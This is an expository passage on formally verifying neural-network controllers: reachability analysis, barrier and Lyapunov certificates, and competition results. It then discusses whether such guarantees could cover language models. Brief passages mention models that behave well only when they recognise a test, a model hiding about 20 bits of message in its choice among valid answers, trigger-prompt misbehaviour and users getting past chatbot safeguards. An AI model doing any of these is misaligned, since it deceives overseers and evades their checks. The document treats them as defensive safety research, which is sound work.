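where F, the dynamics, is a model of how the world responds. Engineers call this a closed loop because the network's output affects its next input. The claim to prove is that, from every starting state in a set X0, the system never enters a set D of unsafe states, either within T steps or ever. F can also depend on disturbances such as wind, and the claim must then hold for every disturbance within stated limits.

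If F consists of straight pieces and T is fixed, one can chain T copies of both the network and F into one feedforward network and use the methods of Section 4. But the number of neurons grows quickly. A controller with 100 neurons that acts 50 times contributes 5,000 neurons, any of which may be unstable. Most verifiers therefore work through the steps one at a time.

### Reachable sets

The verifier encloses X0 in a simple shape, such as a box. It bounds the network's action over that shape, then uses F to compute a new shape that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each step up to T. If none of the shapes for steps 0 to T overlaps D, the system is safe for T steps. An overlap doesn't prove that the system can reach D, because the shape may include states the system can't reach.

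Overestimates feed back into the calculation too. Take a system with one state variable, x′ = x + f(x), and the network

f(x) = ½·ReLU(−x) − ½·ReLU(x).

This network computes −x/2, so the true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic correctly bounds f(x) between −0.5 and 0.5, but adding that range to the range of x puts x′ between −1.5 and 1.5.

| Step | True range | Interval range |
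|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.375 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

Linear bounds, unlike the intervals, preserve the fact that f(x) always pushes x back towards zero. If x lies between −r and r, the lines from Section 3 give f(x) ≤ (r − 3x)/4, so x′ ≤ (x + r)/4. This is at most r/2, which is the true maximum of x′.

If the verifier puts a new box around the states after every step, the boxes can keep growing even when the bounds on each variable are exact. Suppose a system with two state variables rotates by 45 degrees per step. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so the box grows at every step, as intervals did from layer to layer in Section 2, although the true set only rotates. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. A verifier can reduce it by using shapes that rotate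 with the states, such as zonotopes, or by expressing later states as linear functions of the starting state.

### The 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop has an annual competition for closed-loop verifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which had four participating programs and 12 benchmarks containing 23 separate questions. In most of the benchmarks, the physical system moves continuously while the network updates its command at fixed intervals, so the verifier also has to enclose every state the system can reach between updates.

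The table gives running times in seconds for some of the questions. The fourth program, immrax, reported only six results and used a different model of the controller.

| Task | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | holds | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Simplified car: reach a target within 10 s | holds | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller: stay within limits for 1 s | holds | unknown | 67 | 825 |
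| Robot, ordinary training: avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | holds | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Robot, robust training: same task | holds | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor: reach a height and hold it | holds | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Airplane: stay within limits for 2 s | violated | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | open | unknown | – | unknown |

The programs together settled 21 of the 23 questions. One of the other two is whether a network that acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds can balance a pole on a cart. CORA proved that it can, but only from a starting box with each side cut to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. The other, the docking question, remained open for another year. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

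The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. Training can therefore matter more than the choice of verifier, as with the image classifiers in Section 8.

All the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The proofs also cover narrow situations. The cruise-control proof, for example, assumes that the car ahead starts roughly 80 to 100 metres away and brakes in one specified manner, and it covers only 5 seconds. The programs could settle nearly the same questions as in 2025, though JuliaReach cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

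### Branch and bound across time

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies branch and bound to the whole sequence of steps. Its program, CLIPPER, encloses the nonlinear parts of F between linear functions, as a verifier does with a ReLU. It can then carry linear bounds through the network and the dynamics together over many steps.

When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split on a neuron or on the state at any step. For example, it can treat positions above and below 0.3 after 15 steps as separate cases. With the same number of cases, splitting at intermediate steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

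Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 questions from the 2025 competition, replacing continuous motion with discrete steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the four systems that violate theirs. CORA completed eight of the 12. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on cruise control and CORA took 60, but CORA was faster on the car and both robot controllers. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was faster there because those systems rotate the reachable set, and CLIPPER outputs its sets as boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. No program solved the discrete-step versions of the quadrotor or docking questions.

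### Aircraft collision avoidance over time

The properties in Section 5 concern one piece of advice at one moment. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) examines whether such advice prevents collisions. Parts of the real ACAS X system were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two similar systems. VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS tells the pilot to turn. Because these systems use different networks, the results don't apply to the 45 networks in Section 5.

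They divided the space of encounters into small cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. From each reachable cell, they then computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories. They repeated this until a step added no new reachable cells. No later step can then add any, so if every cell in the final set is safe, the system is proven safe for all future time.

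| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions to ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for these questions | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Separation proved when the countdown ends | 390 feet vertically | 1,046 feet horizontally |

A near midair collision means less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation, so both systems are safe under the assumed motion. This method needs a small number of state variables, and each network here has only three inputs. With 12 state variables, as in the quadrotor question, dividing each range into 100 parts would give 10^24 cells.

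The ARCH competition includes a version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder starts about 130 feet below a descending aircraft. The network's advice must keep the two more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps. A pilot can follow each advisory with different accelerations, but the programs checked only two fixed rules: always choose the middle acceleration, or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Under the first rule, the aircraft stay far enough apart for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not for 25.5 and 28.5. Under the second, they do so only for 19.5.

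Even that last proof does not cover everything a pilot might do, because a different acceleration now can change the network's later advice. The violations do break the stated property, but the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so these are not near collisions.

### Certificates

The final set of cells in the aircraft study is one that the system can never leave. A certificate describes such a set with a function instead of a list of cells. A barrier certificate is a function V that satisfies three conditions:

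- V(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x in X0
- V(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x in D
- whenever V(x) ≤ 0, also V(F(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

The system starts where V ≤ 0, and by the third condition every step keeps it there, so it never reaches D. This argument covers unlimited time, although the verifier has to check only one step. Errors cannot build up from step to step.

In the halving example, suppose that x starts between −1 and 1 and that states beyond ±1.5 are unsafe. The function V(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate because |x| ≤ 1 implies |x/2| ≤ 1. The interval calculation in the table above could not rule out an unsafe state at step 2.

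Finding V is usually harder than in this example, because V must also exclude states from which disaster is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so if it is 10 metres from a wall, it can't stop in time. A certificate based only on distance would fail here, but one that compares the stopping distance with the distance left can work if the controller brakes in time.

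A Lyapunov function proves something stronger, that the system settles at a target state x\*. It is a continuous function V that is zero at x\* and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step:

V(F(x, f(x))) < V(x) for every x ≠ x\*.

If this holds wherever V(x) ≤ c, and that region is closed and bounded, a system that starts in the region stays there and approaches x\*. In the halving example, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function.

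### One query to a verifier

Researchers often train V as a neural network. If F is a network too, or contains only operations the verifier supports, one can join everything into a single network that takes a state x and computes

a = V(x) and b = V(F(x, f(x))).

The third barrier condition fails exactly when a ≤ 0 and b > 0. These are linear inequalities on the outputs, so they define an unsafe region U like those in Section 1. The admissible set is a box of states. The region where V ≤ 0 must lie inside this box, because otherwise the system could move to a state that the verifier never checked.

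The safety certificates in Section 8's table have this form. Ladner and colleagues call the set cersyve and explain that each of its networks contains the controller, the dynamics and the safety constraints. For every state in the box, a verifier checks that the certified states satisfy the constraints and that the system cannot leave the certified states. For each control task, the designers supply one certificate after initial training and another after further tuning.

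The drone questions in the same table, from a set called LSNC-ReLU, concern a Lyapunov function V. Each question covers a random ring of states where c1 < V(x) < c2. The ring leaves out the states closest to the target, where V and its decrease both approach zero and even a small error in the bounds would make the proof fail. A proof for one ring does not establish that the drone settles at the target.

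If a certificate fails, the controller may still be safe, since another V might work. Designers can use the counterexample to retrain V, the controller or both. Certificates replace a long calculation over many steps with a search for a suitable function, which is not guaranteed to succeed.

### How hard is the general problem?

Bournez and colleagues, who showed that verification is NP-complete even with four neurons per layer, also studied what happens when such a network runs repeatedly on its own output. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The question is whether some starting state in one box ever leads to a state in another. The difficulty depends on how the problem limits the number of steps T:

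| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T written in unary, as T marks in a row | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

A million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a short problem statement in binary can specify an enormous number of steps. NEXP is like NP, but its certificates can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result does not depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs.

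The proof turns a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a network. The machine has a tape of zeros and ones, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of internal states. The network stores the tape as fractions in base 4, writing each zero as the digit 1 and each one as the digit 3. For example, the symbols 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375 in decimal.

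A fraction whose first digit is 1 is at most 0.5, and one whose first digit is 3 is at least 0.75. The gap lets ReLUs read the first symbol exactly, because

ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the fraction by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read. Here that gives 3.4375 − 3 = 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4, which represents the remaining symbols.

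One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, another stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third stores intermediate results. The fourth is needed because a box contains many starting values that do not represent any tape. It becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and it never decreases after that. The target box requires it to be zero, so such starting values can't produce a false "yes".

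The network then reaches the target exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every repeated network whether it reaches the target. The result also applies to closed loops, since F can make the network's output the next state.

The construction needs unlimited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 12 base-4 digits, and four such numbers have at most 2^128 combinations. On a real computer the network must therefore eventually repeat a state, which makes the question decidable, but there are too many states to check in practice.

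### Why certificates can still succeed

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a particular system can still have a simple certificate. Checking a given piecewise linear certificate takes one query about a single step. For ReLU networks and piecewise linear dynamics, this query is in coNP.

However, some safe systems have no such certificate. If they all had one, an algorithm could try every certificate in turn while also searching for a path to the target. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable.

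Practical controllers may avoid the worst cases because they usually pull the system towards a target, whereas the Turing machine construction multiplies small differences by 4 each time it moves along the tape. Bournez and colleagues believe that the time-limited problem is easier if the network never increases the distance between two states, but they have not proved it.

If each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor L < 1, a certificate always exists, because the states approach a single fixed point and the distance to that point is a Lyapunov function. Errors in the reachable sets also stay bounded: if each step adds an error of at most e, the total never exceeds e/(1 − L). With L = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the total stays below 0.02.

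### The model of the world

Every closed-loop proof depends on F, which comes from physics, measurements or assumptions about people, and small changes in modeling can change the verdict. In the ARCH competition, for example, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved a property of a single pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds. The property fails if the controller reacts continuously, as immrax assumes. It also fails in the version used by Akinwande and colleagues, which approximates the pendulum's motion in discrete steps.

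In the drone questions, F is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the equations of motion. A proof about this network applies to the real drone only if F's predictions are close enough to the drone's real motion. If the predicted next state is always within ε of the real one and V has Lipschitz constant K, the real value of V can exceed the predicted value by at most K·ε. A barrier proof therefore holds for the real drone if it shows that V ≤ −K·ε at each predicted next state. Someone still has to establish ε, and tests of the real drone can only estimate it.

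The aircraft study tested how much its assumptions could change before the proof failed. In VerticalCAS, the intruder flies level and the pilot follows advice with a specified acceleration. The proof held when this acceleration could vary by 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. When the pilot could respond up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable, because the network kept reversing its advice before the pilot acted on it. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

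The proof for HorizontalCAS was more fragile. It assumed fixed speeds, exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, and it failed once the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained networks that gave alerts more often, and these tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second. With position errors of up to 5%, the original networks could give contradictory advice, and the proof failed. It also failed when both aircraft had the same speed. In general, no advice can guarantee safety against an intruder that tries to collide and is at least as manoeuvrable as the aircraft receiving the advice.

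Allowing more behaviour in the model makes a proof more realistic but harder to obtain, because a single unsafe sequence defeats it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a system counts as unsafe under reachability analysis even if the aircraft are very unlikely to follow that sequence. One can instead bound the probability of a collision, but that requires modelling how likely each behaviour is as well as which ones are possible.

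## Could such bounds certify a language model?

No verifier can yet prove that a large language model never gives an unsafe answer. These models are far too large for the methods of Sections 2 to 4, and nobody knows how to describe an unsafe answer with inequalities. Researchers who want guarantees for advanced AI therefore mostly propose verifying something smaller than the model.

### The case for guarantees

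*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing is not enough. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A low failure rate in testing is weak evidence of safety, because people will attack such systems deliberately and because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

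Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The closed-loop proofs in the last section have the same structure, with the dynamics F as the world model and the unsafe set D as the specification.

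The verifier doesn't have to prove that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which could be zero or, say, one in a million. The researchers consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier can stop at any time and report how much of the input space it has not yet covered.

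Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. They want AI to write conventional programs that come with proofs, and they want hardware that runs only such programs. They don't propose to verify language models, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy".

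### Why attention is hard to bound

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and eventually gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Most language models are transformers, which contain attention layers that let each position in the text draw on the others. For a given position, an attention layer computes a score s_i for every position i and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

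p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The weights p_i are positive and add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted average p_1·v_1 + … + p_n·v_n, where the values v_i also depend on the text.

Each attention score is a sum of products q·k in which both factors depend on the text. A layer of a plain ReLU network only multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, which is much easier to bound. For example, suppose q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Both factors lie between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds the product between 0 and 4. But the product equals 1 − x², which is never above 1.

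Linear bounds help here too. Because q and k are both between 0 and 2, q·k is at most 2q and at most 2k, so it is at most their average, q + k, which is always 2. This is half the interval bound but still twice the true maximum. For a single product, the error of the best linear upper bounds can reach a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, which is 1 in this example. Halving both ranges divides this error by four but never removes it. A score in a real model is the sum of dozens of such products, each with its own error.

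Softmax adds another source of error. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both values v_1 and v_2 are 10, their weighted average is always 10. Interval bounds put it between 2.4 and 17.6, because they allow both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88.

Transformers usually also contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each one and divides by their standard deviation. For the list (x, −x), this gives (1, −1) if x is positive and (−1, 1) if x is negative, however small x is. Tiny uncertainty about x can therefore become large uncertainty about the output.

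### The transformers that verifiers can handle

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have about 70,000 parameters, and the best verifier settled 123 of 200 questions about them (Section 8). Ladner and colleagues report that the designers gave each layer only three attention heads and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by constants and adds constants. Two other sets include larger networks with transformer components, but these networks have only four or five inputs. One set has a 203,000-parameter controller for taxiing aircraft, and the other has image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of them built from transformers.

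In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that even a language model with a few billion parameters is wildly larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. A model with three billion parameters is about 40,000 times the size of the competition's vision transformers. Parameter counts can mislead, but language models are also hard to verify because they have many more layers, they usually aren't trained to be easier to verify, and a general guarantee would have to cover far more than small changes to one input.

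A proof about real numbers can be extended to a network that computes with floating-point numbers if the verifier adds a margin for rounding (Section 9). Hatfield-Dodds's further claim that such a proof is irrelevant to the network is therefore too strong in general. For a large language model, however, the margin may be too large to be useful. If a neuron adds 4,096 products, each no larger than 1 in magnitude, the worst-case margin in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1. The actual error is normally far smaller, but a sound verifier can't assume this without further argument.

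Text also changes in discrete steps. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible versions, the sentence has about 9.8 million versions, and running a model on all of them could be feasible. A twenty-word sentence has about 95 trillion. A verifier can cover every combination at once by enclosing the embeddings of all five versions of each word in a box, but the box also contains points that represent no word. This still covers only variations on a single sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens.

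### What counts as an unsafe answer?

Some rules about text are easy to encode. "The highest-scoring next token must not be this one" has the same form as "never turn left" in Section 1. But most harmful answers don't depend on any particular token.

Chatbots also often choose the next token at random, with probabilities that softmax computes from the model's scores. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every possible text has some chance of appearing unless the system discards unlikely tokens. If it doesn't discard them, the claim that the model never outputs a given text is false, so a useful guarantee has to limit the text's probability instead.

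Dalrymple and colleagues use harmful advice from a chatbot as their example of a property that is hard to specify. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world, since a dose of medicine that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

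One could train a second network, the judge, to score answers for harm, then verify the two networks together, with U as the set of scores above a limit. The theorem would then be that the judge never scores an answer above the limit, so a harmful answer that it wrongly scored low would count as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications with learned parts like this, but warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can stop doing so once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

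### A proof about sentences

The competition's safeNLP questions are a working example of verification for language, and they avoid most of these difficulties because each concerns only a small classifier. Ladner and colleagues describe two such classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this. The other classifies sentences about medicine, where bad advice from a chatbot can do harm.

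An existing language network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers. The classifier passes these through 128 ReLUs and outputs two scores, for "positive" and "negative". For each positive sentence, the designers generated variants that should have the same meaning. They changed characters and words, and had the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. Each admissible set is the smallest box containing the embeddings of all of a sentence's variants. The verifier has to prove that the classifier classifies every point in the box as "positive".

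The classifiers are so small that even SuperSimple settled most of these questions (Section 8). The harder problem is that a box of embeddings is not a set of sentences. If an embedding had only two numbers, and "Are you a robot?" and one variant lay at (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4), the box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second.

- A rephrasing that nobody generated might lie at (0.6, 0.5). It is outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover it.
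- "Do you own a robot?" might lie at (0.3, 0.5), inside the box. The proof would then guarantee that the classifier gets this sentence wrong.
- Many points in the box may correspond to no sentence at all. If the classifier fails only at those points, the verifier reports a violation that no user could trigger.

A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, and there is no reason to expect a sentence near most of them. Sentence-BERT is also unverified. The guarantee applies to a new sentence only if its embedding falls inside the box. One can check this by running Sentence-BERT, but only for one sentence at a time.

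The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen messages before they reach a larger model. For example, if the first classifier recognises the robot question, the system could return a prewritten answer and bypass the language model.

### Verifying a gate instead of the model

A filter like this is a gate, a small component that limits what an unverified model can do. Gates can be especially effective for physical actions. Suppose a language model controls a car and can choose a new acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared every 0.1 seconds. The car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. During the next 0.1 seconds it can travel at most about 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would then need about 41.2 metres to stop. The gate can therefore accept any acceleration the model chooses if the wall is at least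 43.3 metres away, and otherwise it applies the brakes.

The proof has to cover the gate, the brakes and the car's motion, but not the language model. The defence *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's authors, recommends a general version of this design called the black-box simplex architecture. In this architecture, an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety.

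Once a user has read dangerous instructions from a chatbot, no later intervention can undo that. A gate for chatbot answers also has to assess their meaning, so it still faces the specification problem. Some rules are much simpler for an AI agent that acts through software. For example, a gate can limit the agent's payments to £100 a day without assessing the reasons for them.

A proof can also determine whether an AI system's program is accepted. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a simple checker accepts or rejects the proof. A checker for the formal language MetaMath has only 300 lines of code. The AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it can't get a false theorem past a correct checker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating programs from C to Rust, with a specification that requires the old and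 new programs to behave alike.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI succeeded in writing verified programs 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was applying the method to the messaging app Signal. Hatfield-Dodds supports writing verified software this way but doubts that it can replace work on the safety of AI models. He expects people to keep using unverified models because machine learning will outperform conventional programs at the tasks it does best.

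Even a correct answer can contain a hidden message. If a million delivery schedules meet the specification, the model's choice among them can encode about 20 bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The model can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker option is to limit how much information the choice among valid answers can carry.

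### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

For proofs about a transformer's own weights, it helps to know how the transformer works. Suppose that one reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Testing every input takes 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. Now suppose that an attention score depends only on the number at its position, and that each number's score is at least 5 higher than that of the number below it. For any input, the largest number then receives at least

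1/(1 + 3·e^(−5)) ≈ 0.98

of the total weight. Checking 63 gaps between neighbouring scores is enough to prove this for all 16.8 million inputs. The remaining step is to show that the other 2% of the weight can't change the answer.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this approach on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to models from 151 training runs. The proofs gave lower bounds on accuracy, the share of inputs a model answers correctly, not guarantees for every input. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the model computed its answers, and a more faithful account of that computation gave tighter bounds.

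The main obstacle was noise in the weights. Real scores don't follow a rule exactly, and if the deviations have no pattern, a short proof has to assume the worst case for each one. These worst-case errors compound as the calculation proceeds, much like the interval errors in Section 2. Large language models pose a further problem because nobody has a comparably complete account of how they work.

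### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

If a proof is infeasible, one can try to estimate the probability of an unsafe output. Random testing is too slow for very rare events. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt begins with three particular words, and each word is drawn at random from a list of 1,000. A random prompt then has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering the misbehavior, so a million random prompts would almost certainly miss it.

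Importance sampling draws the suspicious inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards. If the sampler uses each of the three words half the time in its place, one prompt in eight triggers the failure. Each such prompt is 125 million times as common in the sample as in ordinary use, so the estimate is

(1/8) / 125,000,000 = one in a billion.

A few hundred runs are enough for a good estimate, but only if the sampler first finds the three words. If it misses them, the estimate will probably be zero.

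A second method needs no example of the failure. It measures the margin between the model's scores and the unsafe limit on ordinary prompts, then extrapolates to estimate the probability of a failure. If the margin follows a bell curve and its average is six standard deviations from the limit, the estimate is again about one in a billion. This result depends on the curve's shape far from the observed data, which the tests haven't measured.

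Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared these methods in 2024 on small transformer language models, estimating how often a rare token would get the highest score. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were better than plain random sampling.

Neither method gives a sound upper limit, because both can miss a failure entirely. Like random testing (Section 1), they do not protect against someone who chooses prompts to cause the failure. At a billion prompts a day, even a failure rate of one in a billion means about one failure a day.

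### The dispute over provable safety

Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers matter and why they might or might not occur. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The model might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that covers every temperature below 50 also covers the real temperature if that assumption holds. If a sensor reads 55, a monitor can detect that the assumption has failed and switch to a backup.

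Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Estimating ε is much harder for a model of human behaviour than for a model of a machine.

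Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to refuse any job without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defence replies that nobody has to simulate a whole human body. To rule out infection by a virus, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any viral protein that might let the virus in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would miss toxins, which can harm people without infecting them. The defence concedes that the full scheme is too hard for now.

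Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that a safety specification can include probabilities of harm, so he considers it inaccurate to read the proposal as a promise of zero failures, as some critics do. He is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which explicitly accepts bounds on the probability of failure. The critics' reading fits *Provably safe systems* better, because Tegmark and Omohundro write there that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies or escapes should run only versions that provably obey those requirements.

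People can doubt that AI can be proven safe and still take its risks seriously. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a 2025 book warning that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Its page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we could be wrong about how the real world works. This objection is weaker against narrow claims, such as that a program never exceeds a spending limit, because they depend on far fewer assumptions about the world.

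Another objection is that AI won't help with the work until it is already dangerous. This has become less convincing for finding proofs, since AI systems now prove major theorems, including the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in Section 6. But critics worry more about specifications and world models. Defenders expect AI assistants to draft these and suggest counterexamples, with people checking the results.

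The two sides largely agree about chatbots. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach isn't promising for them, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends electricity grids, supply chains and security software instead. These applications exclude the most familiar use of the general-purpose models that motivated the proposal. The paper argues that verified infrastructure would still limit the damage that such a model, or a person misusing it, could do.
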